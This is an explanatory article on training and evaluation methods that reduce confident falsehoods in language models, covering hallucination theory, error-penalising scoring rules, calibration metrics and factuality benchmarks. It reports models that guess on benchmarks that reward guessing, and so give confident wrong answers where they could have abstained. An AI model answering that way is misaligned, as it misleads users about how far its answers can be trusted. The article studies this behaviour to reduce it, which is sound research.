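# Training methods that reduce confident falsehoods in language models

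## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones. A plausible false statement made without any sign of doubt is a confident falsehood, which researchers more often call a hallucination.

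In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. According to a diagram in the paper, PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Any of the three could have abstained, for instance by answering "I don't know".

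Language models make errors that contradict the prompt and errors that contradict facts outside it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the question contained everything needed to get the right answer, 1. They also asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if the answer was known, and got three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. That prompt did not contain the answer. The difference matters in practice because looking up facts can correct an error about the world but does little for a miscount.

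A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains about 30% of the time when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model's stated confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are correct.

### The training stages

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage optimises something different. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. It adjusts the network to give high probability to each next token in a huge corpus by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the corpus. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

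Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining on a much smaller set of example prompts and responses, so it trains the model to imitate the example responses. Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. It raises the probability of the kind of response that judges favour, either directly or through a separate reward model trained to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model produces and makes high-scoring responses more likely. Preference training with a reward model usually uses reinforcement learning too, so the two categories overlap. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends on whether the final answer is correct.

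The first three objectives are based on what text is likely, what the demonstrators wrote and what the judges liked, not directly on what is true. Outcome-based reinforcement learning does use correctness, but its effect on honesty depends on how much reward the developer gives the model for declining to answer.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang have developed the most detailed theory of how these errors arise. The two papers above are a September 2025 preprint of this work and the revised version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Vempala is at Georgia Tech, and the other three work or worked at OpenAI.

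They first assume that the pretraining text contains no falsehoods. If a model trained on such text still makes errors, bad data cannot fully explain them.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and split them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Now imagine a classification problem called "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model doubles as a classifier for this problem, since it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model

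error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text made up of statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, but a model that classifies it as valid gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. Valid statements that the classifier rejects need a different argument. If such statements make up 10% of the training text, the classifier gets 5% of the test wrong because of them, since only half of the test items are valid. A calibrated model also puts 10% of its output below the cut-off. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and there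 are too few valid statements to make up much of that 10%, so nearly all of it consists of errors.

A single birthday that never occurs in the corpus illustrates the inequality. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. With no information, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the false items and wrong about all the true ones, a misclassification rate of one half. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

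Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, which let a model learn to separate good spelling from bad with a misclassification rate close to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses photographs of pets to illustrate the difference between spelling and facts that follow no pattern. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs in the photographs, but not to determine a pet's birthday.

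A model can fail the classification problem because it represents the subject badly, not only because it lacks knowledge. The network receives DEEPSEEK as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than eight letters, which makes the letters harder to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts correctly. Invented references may be another case. Publications have been a prominent source of confident falsehoods, even though they are mentioned in many places and so should be easy to learn. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

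### Facts seen once

For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the theory gives a number, building on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The estimator approximates the probability that the next draw from a source will be something new as the share of draws so far whose result has appeared exactly once.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. Fifty famous people account for 800 of them, with several mentions each, and 200 other people have one mention each, so 20% of the mentions are of people who appear only once. If questions about birthdays follow the same distribution as the mentions, about one in five will concern somebody the corpus never covered. A base model can only guess a date for those people, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Both papers use this reasoning in their headline example, that a pretrained model should err on at least 20% of birthday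 facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the pretraining data.

In the proof, a model may perfectly memorise every fact it saw once in training. The errors fall on the facts it never saw, and the proof uses the number of once-seen facts to estimate how many of those there are.

The full theorem includes correction terms. If a model is almost perfectly calibrated and trained on N examples, then with at least 99% probability its error rate is at least the once-seen share minus 2/|E| minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. For birthdays with a 20% share, this bound is 18% when N = 100 million and about 8% when N = 1 million, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large corpora. The bound could not be much higher, because the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% for N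 = 100 million. That model memorises what it has seen and picks uniformly otherwise.

The central step of the proof in that supplement treats answers missing from the training data as if they were drawn at random after training. This is valid because a model's output cannot depend on answers that never appeared in its training data. On average, no classifier does better than a coin toss on answers drawn after training.

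### The assumptions, and why the errors are avoidable

Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier: the training text has no errors, each fact is written in only one way, and the training questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing these would raise error rates, which seems right for a lower bound. The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive, because the once-seen result requires answers to be random and independent of one another, and many real facts are not. For example, both readers and models can often guess someone's native language from their name and birthplace.

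Calibration carries most of the load. The notion here is weaker than the one for stated confidence: it concerns the probabilities the model gives to texts, at a single cut-off, and an untrained model that treats all texts alike satisfies it. Why should pretraining produce it? Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, write out the argument. Take the statements above the cut-off, multiply their probabilities by 1 + α, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Let m be the share of the model's output on those statements and d their share of the training text. The cross-entropy loss changes by

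log(1 + αm) − d × log(1 + α)

and the slope of this at α = 0 is m − d, whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument needs a network flexible enough to make that adjustment, which large ones presumably are. The empirical support is thinner. The preprint reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's probabilities match its accuracy closely and the match loosens after reinforcement learning, but those are multiple-choice questions with four options, some distance from free text.

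The inequality also allows a model to avoid errors, for example by always answering "I don't know." Horokh and Rizzo apply the inequality to such a model. It rejects nearly all valid statements, so twice its misclassification rate is close to 1, but its miscalibration is also close to 1, and the lower bound on its error rate falls to about zero. A model that only repeats its training text avoids errors in the same way, since it gives no probability to true statements it has not seen. As a less trivial example, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and abstains on everything else. It makes no errors and is useful within its range. They conclude that the errors are inevitable only for base models. Later training can and should break the calibration that pretraining produced.

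Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining corpus is not enough to do this, because the theorem already allows for abstentions in the training text. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as its sources did on a given kind of question, but whether a source abstained is unrelated to what the model has failed to learn.

### Why guessing pays

Later training reduces confident falsehoods but does not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence to scoring, an explanation that does not depend on the theorem above.

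Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's answer has probability q of being correct, answering scores q on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks examined in the preprint, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, seems to give it less credit than an answer containing factual errors.

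OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

It is harder to establish that this is why models guess. The argument is that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, so behavior that raises scores persists. This is plausible, and people at OpenAI are well placed to know, but the evidence is indirect. It consists of a survey of benchmarks and a demonstration that one method of reducing errors also reduces accuracy. Neither paper trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares the results.

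The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. The expected score from answering is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = q(1 + λ) − λ

which exceeds zero exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ). Call this threshold t. Below it the model does better to abstain. The table shows the thresholds for four penalties, and what they mean for a question on which the model has an 80% chance of being right.

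| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected score from answering at q = 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

To set a particular threshold t, a developer can use a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t). (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, which the *Nature* version corrects to 3.) Awarding t points for abstaining and nothing for an error produces the same choices. With λ = 1, the ranking of the two OpenAI models reverses. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 per hundred questions, and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51. Both would have scored higher, at 0, by abstaining on every question.

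The right penalty depends on the use, because a wrong figure for an elevator's load limit can do far more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, as they did in an experiment with four frontier models, and developers can include the same penalty in the reward for reinforcement learning. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedges such as "I would guess". The rule also depends on something in the model tracking q. If a model's estimate of q is 95% when the true value is 40%, it will still answer under every penalty in the table.

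### Tests and objections

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) report what they describe as the first empirical test of the once-seen bound. They worked mostly with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before. Each training fact was a row listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and the typical error was a row that mixed two films. They controlled the once-seen share by varying how often facts repeated among 10,000 training samples. As that share went from 0 to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

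That is half the rise one would expect from the once-seen share alone. This does not refute the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the once-seen share. But it does mean that one can't predict an error rate from a count of rare facts alone. Miao and Kearns gave up on fitting exact coefficients because they varied too much between kinds of model.

Their other experiment concerns the calibration term. They repeated a small part of the training examples, as little as 5%, which makes a model overconfident about those facts without changing the share of facts seen only once. Errors fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The models tested included transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, fine-tuned on short biographies. This kind of miscalibration therefore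 reduced errors, as one would expect from the inequality. However, the published version (*PNAS*, February 2026) lists as reviewers A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and affiliations match those of two people who developed the theory being tested.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration would not be enough to prevent false statements. They return to a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, the forerunner of the one discussed here, and replace calibration with a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. In their setting, every model that errs innovates, and every model that innovates errs with high probability. Calibration matters only because a calibrated model trained on an incomplete corpus has to innovate. More data does not help a model that keeps innovating.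 The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails for a model that can work out new truths from known ones. The framework also has no prompts. The assumption is reasonable for patternless facts like those in the birthday example, and for such facts a poorly calibrated model that still fills the gaps with inventions seems no safer than a calibrated one.

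A more sweeping objection is that no training could remove the errors. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove this with tools from the theory of computation. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the "true" answer to input number i as something other than what model number i outputs, so every model is wrong on at least one input. They add that no general method can answer some questions, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, so any model that answers all of them must get infinitely many wrong.

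Both arguments depend on what counts as an error. The first defines truth by disagreement with the models, so "I don't know" would count as wrong, like any other output. The second allows the model to output only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues do consider refusal, and say that it "reveals incompleteness". That is true, and it is consistent with the example from Kalai and colleagues, a database with a calculator, which is very incomplete. No computable system can answer every question correctly, but a system that leaves some unanswered need not state anything false.

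## Measuring confident errors before and after training

A developer can test whether training has reduced confident falsehoods by asking the model the same questions before and after training and grading each response as correct, wrong or abstained. The developer should report all three shares, because one can improve while another gets worse. For example, a model that has learned to refuse everything has an error rate of zero but gives no correct answers. Asking the model for a confidence figure with each answer also helps.

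Each question should have one short, settled answer, and no question should appear in the training examples. Knowing whether the model could have learned the answers in pretraining also helps explain its errors. FACTS Parametric, one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), contains only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which most pretraining corpora include. A wrong answer on this test probably means that the model failed to recall a fact it was trained on.

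Test designers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which is risky in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, and the designers keep the 500 or so that it missed. If the same model answers them again, it will get about half right, so its score will rise from 0 to about 50% without any training. Filtering with a model other than the one being tested is safer.

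The prompt also has to stay the same before and after training, and it should be one that works well for the untrained model. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 52% of all questions wrong. With an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, those figures fell to 29% and 6%. A training method should do better than that instruction, not just the plain prompt.

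Small differences can also be chance. On 1,000 questions, an error rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

### Comparing o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini

As described earlier, an error penalty of 1 reverses the ranking and puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. That comparison uses the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues give on OpenAI's page. They ran the test again on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini for the *Nature* paper, and the ranking reversed there too. The table gives both sets of results, with scores per hundred questions.

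| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI's page) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI's page) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | 46% |
| o4-mini (*Nature*) | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini (*Nature*) | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | 43% |

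A much smaller penalty is enough to reverse the ranking. On the figures from OpenAI's page, the two models tie when 24 − 75λ = 22 − 26λ, so λ = 2/49, or about 0.04. On those figures, GPT-5-thinking-mini is the better choice if a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. In the *Nature* run, the models tie at about 0.08.

GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under the plain prompt came from abstaining rather than from knowing less. Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with an instruction to make a best guess, since only correct answers would earn credit, and GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer a further 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of errors. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave under the plain prompt.

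### Checking where the abstentions fall

A model that abstains on half of all questions at random will halve its error rate. It will also lose half of its correct answers, and nothing in its behavior will have become more honest. To detect this, Zong and colleagues use a test in two stages. The model first chooses whether to answer, and after every abstention they require a best guess. They then calculate two figures:

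- error capture, the share of would-be errors on which the model abstained
- correct answer retention, the share of would-be correct answers that it gave

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a summary score. The score is 0 for a model that abstains at random, however often, and 1 for a model that withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its correct ones.

Under the "I don't know" instruction, GPT-5 mini avoided 88% of its errors but kept only 47% of its correct answers, for a score of 0.35. The same calculation on the *Nature* figures for SimpleQA gives a score of about 0.46. Abstaining removed 55.9 of 76.7 percentage points of errors (73%) and preserved 16.0 of 21.8 points of correct answers (also 73%). The SimpleQA score is approximate because the two runs were separate and a model doesn't always repeat its answers.

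### Scoring stated confidence

Stated confidence contains more information than a bare choice between answering and abstaining. There are two common ways to score it. For expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

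The Brier score needs no groups. With c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), it is

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. It gets three of the first five right and two of the second five. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so ECE is their average, 0.25. For the Brier score, the three correct answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each. At 60%, the two correct answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 3.05, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.305.

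Now suppose another model also gets five of the ten right but states 50% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and its Brier score of 0.25 is better too. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

The evaluation also needs a measure of how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the worked example has five correct and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs and the same confidence in 12, so AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6. The model that always states 50% gets 0.5, the value for chance.

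The last row of the table describes the opposite failure, in which a model is far too confident but ranks its answers perfectly.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as in the worked example | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.6 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 95% when correct, 85% when wrong | 0.45 | 0.363 | 1.0 |

That model has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but a developer could eliminate its errors by withholding every answer below 90% confidence. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. Putting the 85% and 95% answers in one group changes the ECE for the same ten answers from 0.45 to 0.40.

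The Brier score partly reflects ranking. When all answers in a group have the same stated confidence, it equals the average squared calibration gap, minus the variance of accuracy between groups, plus p(1 − p), where p is overall accuracy. For the worked example this is 0.065 − 0.01 + 0.25. A model therefore gets a lower, better score when its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model states confidence c, the expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest at c = q. A single Brier score doesn't show which of its parts has changed, so it is best to report AUROC alongside it.

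A method can have lower calibration error and still give a larger share of wrong answers, as Zong and colleagues found with I-CALM. I-CALM is a prompt containing a request for the model's confidence, principles such as truthfulness, and payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence. The researchers compared I-CALM with keeping only the answers in which the model stated the most confidence, and matched the two so that GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the PopQA questions either way. I-CALM had the lower calibration error over all questions, 0.10 against 0.17, but 35.5% of the answers given with it were wrong, against 32.3% with the other method.

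Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. If a model has 0% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and at its maximum when they are all right.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from how often it repeats an answer, without asking how sure it is. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, tested both approaches. When models stated a percentage with their best guess, accuracy rose with stated confidence but was consistently well below it. The paper also measured how often the most common answer came up when a model was asked each question 100 times. For OpenAI's o1-preview, this frequency was close to the model's accuracy. However, repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and can't expose a false belief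 that a model repeats every time.

### Three benchmarks with short answers

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. OpenAI's contractors wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. OpenAI models also had to get each question wrong in at least one of four responses. A second contractor then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped questions on which the two contractors' answers disagreed. A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

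Wei and colleagues summarise the results in an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy when answering. This simplifies to

F = 2 × correct answers / (questions asked + questions answered)

Answering one more question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, on average, 2q to its numerator, where q is the chance of being right, so it raises the expected score whenever q is above F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains, on average, from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. GPT-4o got 60.8% of all questions wrong and almost never abstained, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 36.1% wrong and abstained on 35.0%, but GPT-4o had the higher F-score (38.4 against 35.0). With an error penalty of 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher, at −7.2 against −22.6. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest an error penalty as an alternative.

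*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the set to 1,000 questions and keeps the F-score. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of its answers were dates. The researchers, who work at Google, removed near-duplicates and questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and types of answer, and corrected or removed questions on which sources conflicted. Where they had a choice, they kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

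The results table lists accuracy and the share of questions attempted, from which we can calculate the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of all questions right, so it was wrong on 16.3% and abstained on 64.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 55.3%, wrong on 43.6% and abstained on 1.1%. It led the ranking with an F-score of 55.6, almost twice Claude Opus 4's 28.3, but it also made more than twice as many errors.

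*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them, which could favor OpenAI's models. Models are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is an error penalty of 1. A model that refused every question would have scored 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 in 2025.

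The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, which is about 49% of all questions. On the other 12%, it abstained or gave a partially correct answer.

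This rate measures how often a model answers when it doesn't know, and it is a poor guide to how far to trust the answers it gives. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's, so a user had about as much reason to doubt an answer from either model.

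Press reports have given the wrong denominator for this rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described it as wrong answers divided by total answers, but reported 54% accuracy and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. The Decoder described the rate as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts", which taken literally would always be 100%.

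All three benchmarks test recall without search. Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools answered nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. Short questions also don't show how a model behaves in a long response, which needs to be scored claim by claim. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in long responses.

### Errors in the test itself

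Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. To estimate how many, Wei and colleagues had a third contractor answer 1,000 of its questions. The grader marked 56 wrong, but 15 of those were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the contractor's. The other 28 were due to faults in the data, such as a question that didn't specify driving or flying distance, so about 3% of the benchmark is unreliable. That hardly matters when a model's error rate is 50%, but it would matter a great deal if training had reduced the rate to 5%.

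The grader makes mistakes too. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two. Haas and colleagues looked for harder cases by grading each response ten times and reviewing those where the grades differed most. Numerical answers were a frequent problem. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 wrong. Haas and colleagues therefore added an acceptable range to each numerical answer. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

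Hedged answers are a bigger problem when testing the effect of training. Under the original SimpleQA rules, a response that contradicts the reference answer is wrong even if the contradiction is hedged. Haas and colleagues count a response as not attempted if it lists several possible answers without settling on one. In AA-Omniscience, a response that begins by admitting ignorance and then names two candidates also counts as not attempted. Training a model to be more open about its uncertainty is likely to change this wording, so some errors could become abstentions because the model phrases them differently. A person should therefore read a sample of responses from before and after training.

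The grader and the questions also need to stay fixed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly. Most models score lower on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's October 2026 revision, than on the earlier version because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in the training data. A model that has memorised the answers will make fewer errors on the test and just as many elsewhere. SimpleQA is entirely public, so this is a concern for any model trained since late 2024. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of the AA-Omniscience questions. For the new version, Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions across 86 models. Scores on the public ones were on average 0.2 points lower, whereas widespread memorisation would have made them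 higher.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric" question. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and no training. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors.

The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score per question for two of the models. "Plain" means the question did not mention scoring, and "stated" means it did.

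| Model | Plain, λ = 0 | Plain, λ = 1 | Stated, λ = 0 | Stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The score at λ = 0 is accuracy, and accuracy minus the score at λ = 1 is the error rate. On plain questions, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from about 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. It also lowered their accuracy by 10 and 7 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. About a third of the answers it withheld were correct for Gemini 3 Pro, and about a fifth for GPT-5.

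When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. The zero-penalty result came from a different procedure: the instructions ruled out abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. At a penalty of 1, the check already helped on plain questions, so penalising errors is enough to favor it even if the model isn't told about the penalty.

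Stating the rule has effects of its own. GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check. With a stated penalty of zero, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so a plain accuracy test had understated how many questions it could answer. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

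Plain questions are closer to real use, since users rarely state a threshold. They can also test whether the model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which questions with a stated penalty cannot. It makes sense to run both kinds of question before and after training.

Kalai and colleagues want the main leaderboards, not just specialised tests, to give credit for abstaining, and one of them now does. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' general ranking gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to its "non-hallucination rate". Although accuracy counts for twice as much, the combination discourages guessing. For example, a model might get half of the questions right and a quarter wrong, and abstain on the rest. If the non-hallucination rate is one minus the hallucination rate, answering one more question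 raises that model's expected score only when the answer has about a two-in-three chance or better of being correct.

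## Choosing the examples for supervised fine-tuning

The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning rarely know which facts the model learned in pretraining. Suppose an example asks where Blaine Willenborg was born and gives the answer "Miami". If the model already links Willenborg to Miami, the example trains it to use that link. If it doesn't, the model can reduce the training loss either by memorising this one answer or by learning that questions of this form should be answered with a city. Learning the general pattern also affects its answers about other people, including people it learned nothing about in pretraining.

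### Two experiments from 2024

This idea was a common conjecture until Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before fine-tuning, the model answered each question 170 times. For each of ten prompts, it gave one "greedy" answer, built from the most probable token at each step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They counted a question as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and 36% of the questions were unknown. For another 24%, the greedy answer was right with every prompt.

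The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. The more unknown questions the training set contained, the lower the test accuracy. Over all the training sets and training lengths, the results roughly followed a straight line:

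test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of all training examples that are known and that the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the same share for unknown examples. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should therefore score about 44%, and one that has learned a set of only unknown facts should score about 29%. The actual score with only unknown facts was 25.8%.

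Much of the damage was to facts the model could state reliably before fine-tuning. When trained only on facts that were new to it, a model still answered 96% of the easiest test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 56% after 50 passes through the data.

The unknown examples hurt accuracy late in training because the model learned them much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples barely changed accuracy.

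In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model responds to questions it can't answer with a "blind guess", the mix of responses that gives the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, regardless of the question. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

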